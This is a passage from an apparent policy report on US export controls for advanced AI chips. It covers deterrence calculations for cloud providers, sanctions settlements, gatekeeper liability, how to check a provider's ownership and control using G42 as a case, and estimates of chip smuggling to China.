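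Suppose a customer that secretly belongs to a Chinese group offers a provider a contract worth $200 million in revenue and $50 million in profit, and the provider would have to break the rules to serve it. Suppose also that the chance of detection is 20 per cent at a hyperscaler and 10 per cent at a small regional firm. These figures are guesses, but there is some reason for the gap. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, points out that an established organisation has more employees and outside contractors who might blow the whistle.

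Defenders of the hyperscalers would estimate that being caught would cost a hyperscaler roughly $3 billion in fines, lost government business and delayed approvals, but would cost a regional firm at most about $300 million, because that is all a court could collect from it.

| Provider and what it risks | Chance of detection | Loss | Expected loss | Gain | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler: fines, government business, approvals | 20% | $3 billion | $600 million | $50 million | Yes |
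| Regional firm: its collectable assets | 10% | $300 million | $30 million | $50 million | No |
| Hyperscaler: a modest fine only | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | $50 million | No |
| Regional firm: its future supply of chips | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | $50 million | Yes |

The lower half of the table keeps the same contract and chances of detection but changes the losses, and both answers reverse. Suppose the government depends on the hyperscaler too heavily to exclude it from anything and will only fine it. A fine of half the contract's value, the rate in Amazon's 2020 sanctions settlement, would be $100 million. Amazon got that rate partly for reporting itself, so a company that waited for investigators should expect a higher fine. A fine of twice the contract's value would bring the expected loss to $80 million. That is enough to deter, but only by a thin margin, whereas on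 the defenders' figures the expected loss was twelve times the gain.

Suppose also that the regional firm plans a $2 billion expansion that relies entirely on American chips, and that a detected violation would end it. The firm would then refuse the contract even if the chance of detection were only 3 per cent.

Real cases give some support to both changes. In 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a leading American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252.5 million over re-exports to China. According to Mondaq's *Export enforcement update*, this was twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allowed. BIS also ordered a three-year ban on the company's exports, but suspended it for as long as the company keeps to the settlement. The fine was substantial, but the ban would have done more damage to the company and its customers. A ban on Amazon or Microsoft would be even harder to carry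 out, because federal agencies rely on their clouds.

Small firms can also escape penalties, because they cannot afford them. Coastal, a California manufacturer, sold about $400,000 worth of brushes through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) counts 18 violations over three years. BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million but suspended it for a year because Coastal had shown it could not pay much. Mondaq's *BIS settles with semiconductor equipment manufacturer that exported EAR99 technology* adds that Coastal either had no formal export compliance policy at the time or did not know it needed a licence.

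Losing chip supply is a different kind of threat, because the supplier can impose it without waiting for the government. Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible diversion, on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the official account gives no reason for Nvidia's step, mentions no Entity List designation and announces no charges. A regional firm that buys all its advanced chips from one American company could quickly lose its supply of new ones. But Nvidia acted months after Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, which would have weakened any deterrent effect, and chips already installed would have kept running.

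State backing also complicates the regional firm's side of the calculation. A government that wants a national AI industry may cover the firm's fines, or value a relationship with a Chinese partner for reasons unrelated to the firm's profits. It may also restrain the firm because it has far more at stake with Washington than the firm does. The formula doesn't show which of these applies in a particular country, so an assessor has to find out.

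The chance of punishment also depends on the enforcers. In a joint statement about Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations and said export penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. But in December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that, according to one source, cases "died inside Commerce" and the department's investigators turned to the FBI instead. Both accounts could be true. If the insiders are right, the chance of punishment is lower for every provider, and a provider with friends in the department might reasonably think its own is lower than most.

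### The hyperscalers' export and sanctions record

Microsoft and Amazon have both settled cases in this area, and the official documents describe the failures in some detail.

On 6 April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay a combined $3,327,896.86 to BIS and to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that enforces economic sanctions. The BIS part concerned seven occasions between December 2016 and December 2017 when staff at Microsoft's Russian subsidiary arranged software licences for two organisations on the Entity List. One was a federal construction body involved in the bridge from Russia to occupied Crimea, and the other was United Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds the Russian navy's warships. Employees placed the construction body's orders in the names of unlisted parties and added the shipbuilder's licences to the agreements of its unlisted affiliates. BIS set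 its penalty at $624,013 and credited $276,382 against the OFAC settlement.

OFAC's part was larger, at $2,980,265.86 for 1,339 apparent violations. OFAC attributes 1,252 of them to the sanctions over Russia and Ukraine, 30 to those on Iran and 3 to those on Syria, and the rest involved Cuba. The sales came to more than $12 million. Eckert Seamans' *Microsoft Agrees to Pay Nearly $3M for Alleged OFAC Sanctions Violations* lists incomplete or inaccurate information about end customers and weak screening against lists of restricted parties among the causes. A cloud provider that rents out AI chips must also identify its end customers correctly and screen them against such lists.

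On 8 July 2020, Amazon agreed to pay $134,523 for having sold goods and services between 2011 and 2018 to people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, to staff of sanctioned countries' embassies, and to people on the American sanctions list. Most of the sales were of low-priced retail merchandise, and the total was only about $269,000. OFAC (2020) found that Amazon's screening software let through addresses in "Yalta, Krimea" because it recognised neither the city nor the alternative spelling. It also missed orders to Iranian embassies in other countries, some of them for personal security products, and in several hundred instances failed to flag the correctly spelled names and addresses of listed people. Amazon was also late in reporting 362 transactions that a temporary licence would have permitted if it had reported them within ten days.

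OFAC could have fined Amazon up to $1.04 billion and Microsoft up to $404.6 million, but it judged both cases non-egregious, and both companies had reported themselves. Comparing the penalties with the sales gives a rough idea of how severe each was, although BIS and OFAC use different scales and the conduct varied.

| Company | Authority | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales |
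|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2020) | OFAC | About $269,000 | $134,523 | 0.5 |
| Microsoft (2023) | OFAC | Over $12 million | $2,980,266 | Under 0.25 |
| Applied Materials (2026) | BIS | About $126 million | $252.5 million | 2 |
| Coastal (2026) | BIS | About $400,000 | $1.7 million, suspended | 4.2 |

Self-reporting probably explains the two clouds' light penalties better than favouritism does. For a non-egregious violation that a company discloses itself, OFAC starts from half the value of the transaction. Amazon paid exactly that, even though OFAC counted its size and sophistication against it. OFAC lists several far smaller companies that paid more than Amazon in 2020, including the international shipping firm Eagle Shipping, which paid $1,125,000, but the list does not give the value of their transactions.

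Self-reporting counts in the hyperscalers' favour. Amazon ran an internal investigation before receiving any subpoena, then added compliance staff and rebuilt its screening. A company needs a working compliance department to find its own violations, so a few modest settlements can be a better sign than none. If Humain or a new Malaysian operator has a clean record, the reason may be good behaviour, a short trading history or a lack of investigation.

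Neither case involved advanced chips, and Amazon's mostly concerned its retail business rather than its cloud. But the Microsoft case shows a weakness in the deterrence calculation, which treats the company as a single decision-maker. Local employees placed those orders. They stood to gain from a sale and had little personal stake in Microsoft's standing with the US government. A hyperscaler has thousands of sales staff in that position, and they may not consider a $3 billion loss to the company at all.

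Cadence, an American company that sells chip design software, had the same problem on a larger scale. For more than six years, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary supplied a Chinese university through a front company. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of its part in military and nuclear simulation. Employees of the subsidiary hid the real destination from Cadence's export compliance staff, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$140 million penalty for illegal exports*. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million, after the two agencies had credited each other's penalties. Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* reports that it must also complete two internal audits. The authorities were able to penalize the American parent, which is consistent with the argument from legal reach, but its compliance system had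 failed because employees gave it false information.

An assessor needs to know whether a provider's compliance department can see a customer's details without relying on the salesperson who wants the deal, not just that the department exists.

### Providers as gatekeepers

Policing customers is a different task from obeying the law. Legal scholars have studied it for decades in connection with accountants, lawyers and banks, whose clients sometimes use them to commit fraud. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. A cloud provider fits that description well, since a customer with no chips of its own cannot train a model if nobody will rent to it.

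Kraakman set several conditions, which Hu summarises:

- Punishing the wrongdoer directly does not work well enough.
- The third party lacks sufficient private reasons to stop the misconduct.
- It can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.
- It can reliably prevent it.

Direct punishment is clearly weak here. The wrongdoer is usually a company in China, and Hu describes how hard it is to prosecute anyone abroad without an extradition treaty or help from local authorities. Private incentives also fall short, since the provider keeps the profit from a bad customer while the damage to American security falls on others. A hyperscaler's concern for its reputation offsets part of this problem. A neocloud with loan payments due has much less financial cushion, and a state-backed firm has whatever incentives its government gives it. These two conditions explain why governments want providers to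 act as gatekeepers, while the other two help identify which providers would be good at it.

For detection, a hyperscaler can spread the cost of identity checks, billing records and audits over millions of customers. It has to automate the work because no staff could review that many individually, and automation produces mistakes like Amazon's failure to flag "Krimea". A regional firm with a dozen large tenants can send someone to meet each of them, so it may know its customers better than Google does if it makes the effort. A bare-metal neocloud is less able than either to notice what a customer is doing, but it still knows who pays the bill. Detection becomes much harder for all of them when customers buy through a reseller.

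Prevention looks easier because any operator can cut off an account, but the customer can then go elsewhere. Hu makes the same point about gatekeepers in general, noting that a wrongdoer can switch to one who is less vigilant or more corruptible. If Oracle turns away a Chinese company and an operator in Johor accepts it, Oracle's own record stays clean but the company still gets access to the chips. A hyperscaler's refusal matters most for very large clusters, which few other companies can supply. State-backed firms may also find it hard to refuse a customer introduced by their own government.

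Hyperscalers are better at detection because they have more money and experience, but a regional firm could match them if its customer list were small enough. Prevention depends less on the individual provider than on whether its competitors apply the same rules.

The history of gatekeepers in finance is a reason to be cautious about relying on reputation. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, treats the American energy company's collapse as a model of "gatekeeper failure". Auditors, analysts and lawyers had staked their reputations on the company, and relying on them proved a mistake. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, describes three recurring weaknesses. Gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch, may care more about escaping liability than preventing harm, and may leave the checking to each other when several work on one transaction. Large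 clouds are vulnerable to the first weakness, given what Patel has said about ByteDance's importance to Oracle and Google. The chain of landlord, operator and reseller makes the last more likely.

Tuch suggests encouraging gatekeepers to pool what they know, because each may have too little information alone to become suspicious. In cloud computing, the landlord, operator and reseller would share information about a customer before any of them signed it up. Hyperscalers and small operators could both take part, though they might object to sharing customer lists with competitors.

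### The regulatory-capture objection

Some critics think the preference for hyperscalers has more to do with market power than with security. The most quoted version of this argument is *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which the research firm SemiAnalysis published days after the Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule. It described the rule as in effect "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google" and argued that officials had plainly written it to favour these three over foreign providers and neoclouds from the middle tier of countries. American hyperscalers would probably get Universal status through an easy application, and nearly all of them already kept enough computing power at home to meet the caps. A local provider without approval would have to share a national allocation that one company could use up with a single cluster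 costing around $1 billion.

Some of their own analysis is evidence against the charge. They expected Microsoft's plans in Malaysia to take it up to the limit, and they put Oracle "way over the limitations". They thought the largest neoclouds, including G42 and CoreWeave, would keep expanding in allied countries and get licences for the rest. Smaller operators were likely to suffer, as were landlords who had built data centres in places like Johor.

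Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not campaign for the rule either. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, found this odd because the rule could remove many of their competitors. Goodrich replied that no industry welcomes a regulator over most of its business, and compared the companies to carmakers who once opposed seatbelts.

Oracle went further and attacked the rule in public, although as an American company it could have applied for Universal status. Glueck wrote on 5 January 2025, before the rule was published, and some of what he criticised changed. He expected it to take effect after 60 days, for example, but companies got 120 days to comply. His main complaint, which does not depend on such details, was that Universal status "shackles" its holders to BIS in perpetuity. It would tie ordinary commercial data centres to FedRAMP High, a standard for the government's most sensitive unclassified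 data, with annual outside audits and strict rules on staff. He saw no reason to apply this to thousands of existing sites, and said it would change the economics of building data centres everywhere. He also told officials who said they were protecting American clouds from foreign competition that the companies did not need their help.

Oracle stood to lose more than any other American cloud if Patel and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis were right about its overseas capacity. Heim also wondered on ChinaTalk how much of the outcry reflected real costs and how much came from companies seeing a chance to kill the rule under a new administration. But Oracle could still be right about costs, and on this point Glueck and SemiAnalysis support each other. Expensive security and reporting requirements burden everyone, but a company with Oracle's revenue can pay for them and a small Malaysian operator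 may not be able to. A rule can therefore strengthen the largest firms even if none of them asked for it.

The charge of capture is strongest where a requirement keeps out small firms without reducing diversion or misuse. Goodrich's answer about the Nepalese supplier works for chip inventories and customer checks, because a provider that can't manage those shouldn't hold the chips. It works less well for a government data standard applied to a building that holds no government data. The 2025 rule at least made the hyperscalers apply and meet conditions, which an American company in Malaysia doesn't have to do under the exemptions that have replaced it.

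The opposite danger is giving the largest firms too much power over everyone else. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of private firms as public enforcers, describes them as a promising tool for regulators that lack resources, which is how Goodrich describes BIS. The study also warns that a badly designed system creates a wide area of "unaccountable authority". If a handful of clouds decide which start-ups in Brazil or Indonesia may rent advanced chips, those start-ups will want a way to appeal mistakes.

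### Headquarters as a stand-in for reliability

The five-country exemption treats an unknown American neocloud the same as Microsoft. Such a company might be a year old, have borrowed $400 million, and rent space in someone else's building in Johor. Legal reach gives it a real advantage over a Malaysian competitor, although Coastal also had its headquarters in the United States. None of the other arguments for trusting hyperscalers applies to it. It has no large business or famous name to protect, and most of its money belongs to lenders. It may have no compliance staff, does not control the site, and has no history with BIS. Penalties would deter it about as much as they would deter a small regional firm that risks only what a court could collect, except that it is more likely to be caught and its managers face personal risk.

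There is still a reasonable case for the headquarters test. A provider's headquarters are quick to check, and BIS does not have the staff to vet every applicant. Legal reach also supports the other safeguards. A foreign provider with excellent controls could drop them next year and the United States would have few ways to make it restore them, whereas an American company that did the same would face subpoenas. For a small deployment, the test may be enough.

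The headquarters exemption gives an American provider no reason to check its customers well, because in Malaysia, for example, it can get chips faster than its local rivals whether or not it checks them. Partnoy described a similar problem among financial gatekeepers. He argued that some of them, such as credit-rating agencies, may owe their success less to a reputation for accuracy than to "regulatory licences", which are valuable rights that exist only because a regulation creates them. A gatekeeper with such a right can keep its customers even if it damages its reputation, because they need it anyway. If BIS instead granted providers a status after examining them, and could withdraw it for bad conduct, they would have a reason to check their customers well.

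A company can also change its headquarters without changing how it operates. If G42 tried to meet BIS's condition of becoming American by setting up a parent company in Delaware, its data centres, engineers and customers would stay the same. American officials would gain more power to investigate it, which has some value, but they would learn nothing new about how it runs its business.

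## Checking ownership, control and jurisdiction

The current rules are based on where a provider or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. An assessor also has to find out who owns the provider, who can direct it without owning it, and which courts can compel it to act. The owners, the controlling party and the courts may be in different countries. For example, an operator in Johor could have Malaysian shareholders, depend on a Chinese tenant that guaranteed its bank loan, and be subject only to Malaysian courts.

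### The headquarters and ultimate-parent test

The chip controls originally depended mainly on destination, so a Chinese group could order chips for a subsidiary in a country outside the restrictions. BIS closed this gap on 17 November 2023, when a test of the recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent took effect. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, officials would normally presume approval for exports to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia, but would presume denial if the recipient had a Chinese parent.

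The AI Diffusion Rule left the test in doubt. In January 2025, BIS moved the existing requirement for the most powerful chips into the same section as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule that May, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement had lapsed too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, added to the confusion in May 2026 by finding that BIS's non-enforcement policy was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until Congress had received it (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

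BIS replied to the exporters on 31 May 2026 that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated on 17 June, confirmed that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing the chips, which is how most data centres buy them.

One sentence of the May guidance protects existing sites. "Bona fide operators" of data centres do not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips until further notice from BIS, if their activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR. BIS did not define the phrase or say how long the relief would last. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent that bought H100s in summer 2025, thinking the requirement had lapsed, cannot be sure that it qualifies. It can probably keep its servers running for now, but the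 sentence does not cover new purchases or declare the old ones lawful.

BIS's later position on remote access makes this relief even less certain. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and National Law Review notes that it did not expressly include renting computing power to such an entity. If BIS is right that the rule covered rentals all along, an operator that served Chinese companies in 2025 may not have acted consistently with the EAR, and so may not qualify for the relief.

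The guidance also gives no percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent. A company with a 60 per cent owner in Shenzhen is an easy case, but one with a 35 per cent owner there and hundreds of tiny shareholders is harder, because the largest holder might win every vote. BIS's November 2026 rule partly makes up for this by requiring exporters and data centres to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A company can therefore fall outside the licensing test and still have ties that its suppliers need to know about.

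### Tracing the shares

The check starts with the company that will own the chips and follows its ownership upwards to identifiable people, a government, or a listed company with widely spread shares. An applicant's ownership chart is unverified until documents support it, and the best documents are extracts from official registers, shareholders' agreements and audited accounts. Accounts are especially useful because a parent company normally has to include its subsidiaries in its own accounts, so a Chinese group that controls an operator may list it in its filings in China.

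BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes several warning signs, such as a customer that refuses to say where its ultimate parent is, shares an address with a company on a government restriction list, or gives a law office or virtual office as its place of business. BIS also tells exporters to check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, when the controls began. That check alone would flag much of the AI data-centre industry, including many honest firms. The founding date is more informative when a company places a very large order within weeks of registering and cannot explain where the money came from.

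A share register may not show who really owns a company, because a nominee can hold shares in their own name under a private agreement with the real owner. The assessor therefore needs to know who paid for the shares, who receives the dividends and who can order a sale. For example, if a schoolteacher in Johor owns 51 per cent of a company with $300 million of servers, the company's bank records will be more useful than the register.

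Control is harder to judge after a company restructures, because the change may be genuine. A Chinese group might sell its Singapore subsidiary to a former executive or move its holding company abroad. If the same managers, lenders and customers remain, and the seller lent the buyer the purchase price, control has probably not changed. A buyer who paid a market price with independent money and replaced the managers has a much stronger claim to control the company.

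Thresholds can also mislead. Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, Entity List restrictions would extend automatically to companies that listed organisations own by half or more. BIS (2025) counts direct and indirect holdings, adds together the stakes of several listed owners, and treats a company that the rule already covers as a restricted owner in its turn. This produces some odd results:

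| Ownership of the operator | Listed companies' economic share | Automatically covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the operator | 25% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 49% of a holding company, which owns all of the operator | 49% | No |
| Two listed companies own 30% and 20% of the operator | 50% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 10% and can appoint most of the directors | 10% | No |

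BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 after a trade agreement with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the rule will then return unless BIS acts again. Under the rule, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, an exporter that knows a listed company has a stake, but cannot find out how large it is, would have to get a licence. An assessor can apply the same approach now by treating an unknown percentage as a reason to stop.

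### Control without a majority

The 10 per cent owner in the table controls the operator through the board. An assessor has to check the articles of association and the shareholders' agreement for powers to appoint directors, veto budgets or approve the chief executive. The assessor also has to check convertible loans, because a lender with no shares may later be able to convert its loan into a majority stake.

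A customer can also gain control through financing. Suppose an operator borrows $400 million to buy servers, and one tenant supplies 80 per cent of its revenue and guarantees the loan. The operator could hardly refuse that tenant anything, whoever owns the shares. Loan agreements, guarantees and a list of the largest customers would show this dependence. The parties could still hide a side agreement, so it would help to have directors certify in writing that none exists, because a false certificate gives an American prosecutor or a business partner grounds to act.

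Founders and senior staff matter because they choose customers and run the systems. Their past employers, other directorships and outside business interests are better evidence than their nationality. Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, gave up American citizenship for Emirati citizenship, but an assessor can learn little about his business ties from either. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 does not allow Chinese nationals to work at its data centres. This rule probably reduces one risk, but it would not exclude a manager of another nationality who owes a Chinese company money.

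A supplier can influence a provider that cannot operate without it. An assessor should ask for an equipment inventory by manufacturer and for the maintenance contracts, which show who can log in remotely or withhold spare parts. The inventory should cover network switches, cameras and cooling controls as well as servers. The assessor should also identify the telecoms company that connects the building.

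### State shareholders and American courts

A state shareholder can direct a company for reasons that never appear in the company's accounts. An assessor can find useful evidence in a sovereign wealth fund's founding decree, its rights to appoint directors and the other posts those directors hold. This evidence will not show an informal instruction from a minister, so the assessor also has to judge the government's relations with Washington and Beijing.

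BIS will have trouble getting documents or collecting a fine from a provider with no people or property in the United States. The provider can reduce this problem by agreeing in a contract to accept the jurisdiction of American courts, appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and allow audits. A state-owned provider should also waive sovereign immunity, because American law generally protects companies majority-owned by a foreign state from civil suits, with exceptions such as the one for commercial activity.

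Contractual promises can be hard to enforce. The right to sue usually belongs to a chip seller or cloud partner, which may not want to take a good customer to court. A judgment also has to be enforced where the provider's assets are, and a foreign court may refuse. A provider's promises are therefore more credible if it has assets in America. G42 has some, including a cluster in California that runs on chips from the American company Cerebras.

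Local law may also forbid what the contract promises, for example by restricting the release of customer data. Semafor notes that China, like the United States with its CLOUD Act, has data laws that apply beyond its borders. A provider with a Chinese parent could receive conflicting orders from the two governments.

### G42's break with China

G42 is an example of how much an outsider can establish about a provider's ownership and control. The company started in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. Its investors include the sovereign fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Microsoft, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات*. Silver Lake paid about $800 million for a minority stake in 2021.

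American officials worried about G42's use of Huawei equipment, its shares in Chinese technology companies, and critics' claims that some of its portfolio companies were linked to Chinese military and intelligence firms. They also worried about Xiao's past work with DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm that American investigators connected to surveillance. DarkMatter broke up after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi to assess Sheikh Tahnoon, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*.

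CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* gives the fullest public account of what G42 did next. A senior G42 representative told a group of American researchers who visited in late 2024 that the company had sold its passive investments in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor in November 2023. G42 also said it was scrapping $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, although one representative admitted that much of it had already lost a lot of value. Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 could not work with both sides.

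In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The deal reportedly forbids G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and requires Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or militaries. It came with an intergovernmental assurance agreement. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, said the company's security controls came from that agreement and promised to keep them after the UAE's promotion to Country Group A:5.

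These terms gave Microsoft more power than its board seat did. One director can read board papers and object but cannot outvote the rest. But G42 would find it much harder to operate without Microsoft's technology and customers.

The best-supported part of G42's account is that it removed Huawei hardware. Microsoft officials told the researchers that their staff had watched workers strip out the equipment and discard it. Microsoft was not a neutral witness, because it had a large financial interest in Washington accepting G42. But it also depends on American export licences, so a false statement would have been a serious risk.

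The sale of the investments is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, a newer Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. CSIS concluded that this looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment. A shareholding in ByteDance does not let ByteDance give orders to G42, but the people who run G42 may still profit from Chinese technology companies and value good relations with them, which could affect how firmly G42 refuses them as customers.

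The researchers also had doubts because Beijing had not publicly complained about the scrapping of Chinese equipment, which they thought might point to a quiet understanding between the two governments. This is speculation, since Beijing could have stayed silent for many reasons. They also noted that Lunate advertises a fund holding Alibaba and other Chinese shares, but an index fund is weak evidence of a strategic tie. The Emirati government's position is more relevant. One official told the researchers the country had to decouple from China in an "isolated part of our economy", while another called complete decoupling "anathema". G42's separation from China therefore depends on whether the government can keep AI apart from its other business with Beijing. The Emirati embassy in Washington had helped arrange the visit, so the researchers mostly heard from people who wanted them to believe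 the government could do this.

### What "become U.S. companies" could mean

BIS expects G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again for licence-free access to chips. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean that the two must have their headquarters in the United States, though the rule does not say so. The possible changes would have very different effects:

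| Change to G42 | Who would appoint its directors | What Washington would gain |
|---|---|---|
| New holding company in an American state, same shareholders | The same people as now | Legal power over the parent |
| Headquarters and senior managers move to America | The same people as now | Legal power over the parent and its managers |
| Sale of a minority stake to American investors | Mostly the same people | Perhaps an American director with access to information |
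| Sale of a majority to an American company | The buyer | An American owner that can replace the management |
| Separate company for the chips, with an American-controlled board | American directors, for that company only | Influence over the chips but not the rest of G42 |
| US government stake with a veto | Mostly the same people | Power to block certain decisions |

The five-country exemption accepts a company if either it or its ultimate parent has American headquarters. Read literally, the exemption could let G42 receive chips in all five countries without a licence just by moving its head office to the United States, even if its ultimate parent remained Emirati.

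Putting the chips in a separate company is probably the most practical way to change who controls them without selling G42. The United States already has a similar arrangement for some foreign-owned defence contractors, in which government-approved American citizens vote the foreign owner's shares. The new company's directors would need authority over customers, staff and equipment. Even then, the data centres would be in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government could give orders to anyone on site.

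Becoming American would also damage G42's business. The company sells "sovereign AI", promising governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa that they will keep legal and political control over their computing. An American G42 would come under the CLOUD Act. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the pitch. G42 already has American subsidiaries and shareholders, so the promise may be weaker than it sounds, but an American parent would make that weakness obvious to every customer.

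G42 appeared to be seeking American investment in 2026. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that it was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*. In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks. EnterpriseAM links these talks to the possible sale of a majority stake, while Al Bayan describes them only as an attempt to raise billions of dollars. By early November G42 had said only that it had substantial American ties and kept its options under review. BIS did not answer EnterpriseAM's questions.

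Washington may not insist on the deadline. EnterpriseAM suggests that it could be a checkpoint in case chips or know-how reach China, leverage in wider economic talks, or a first step towards a government stake like the one in Intel. The UAE also has leverage as a large investor in American AI companies. An assessor should therefore judge G42 on its present ownership and reassess it if a transaction closes.

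### The hyperscaler's local partners

Ownership checks matter even for a hyperscaler, whose parent is easy to identify, because its data centres abroad may depend on companies that would need careful checking if they applied for chips themselves. When the CSIS researchers visited the Emirates, for example, G42 and its data-centre company Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft, with room for some 80,000 to 90,000 H100s. G42 owned 60 per cent of Khazna. In 2021 the rest belonged to e&, a state-owned telecoms company that signed an agreement with Huawei in February 2024 to make its networks, including data centres, more energy-efficient. Shareholdings change, so an assessor needs a current shareholder register.

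Amazon has a similar connection through its $1 billion cloud agreement with e&, announced in October 2024, which combines Amazon's cloud with e&'s networks. The researchers could not tell whether Huawei's work would affect American-run data centres. Amazon could probably answer this question by showing which equipment carries its traffic and who maintains it.

For a joint site, the assessor should read the lease and the partnership agreement as well as the ownership chart, to check whether the landlord could keep the servers if Microsoft stopped paying rent or left after a dispute. The partner may also have a right to approve new customers or reserve capacity for its own. The Emirates list is unlikely to reveal such terms, because a landlord that only supplies the building is presumably neither an ultimate consignee nor an end user.

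American companies can also have foreign shareholders with influence. The UAE has invested in OpenAI and xAI, which are both on the list as American companies. Those investments do not make either company Emirati, but an assessor who asks G42 about Microsoft's rights should ask OpenAI the same questions about its Emirati investors.

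## Checking that the chips stay where they were sent

Ownership records show who could order a provider to move its chips, but not whether anyone has done so. To find that out, an assessor has to compare the chips the exporter shipped with those still in the building. Many chips have gone missing in recent years, though nobody knows the number precisely.

### How many chips have gone missing

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, gives the best current estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025: about 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of all AI computing power in China. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

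Epoch estimated the number of chips diverted to China in two ways. The first started with the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch reduced this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered cases. The second method multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents and the second about 700,000.

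The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch's central guess is a quarter, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. In a rough version of the calculation, counting three-quarters of the servers in the largest case, half the chips in the second largest and all the small cases, then subtracting a fifth for reporting errors, leaves about 150,000 H100 equivalents. The total would be about 600,000 if a quarter of smuggling comes to light, 190,000 at 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

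The two largest cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and no court has ruled on either. If Megaspeed lost nothing, the same rough calculation would give about 430,000.

Trade records also suggest a large flow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as different treatment of goods in transit, but this gap is very large. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, identified just 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million. It counted only chips that the available documents explicitly named, so its total is a minimum.

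### The prosecutions, by kind of firm

In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China. Epoch describes the defendants as Supermicro insiders and the buyer as a pass-through company. Prosecutors allege that the buyer could not store or use everything it ordered, which an inspection of its premises could have revealed.

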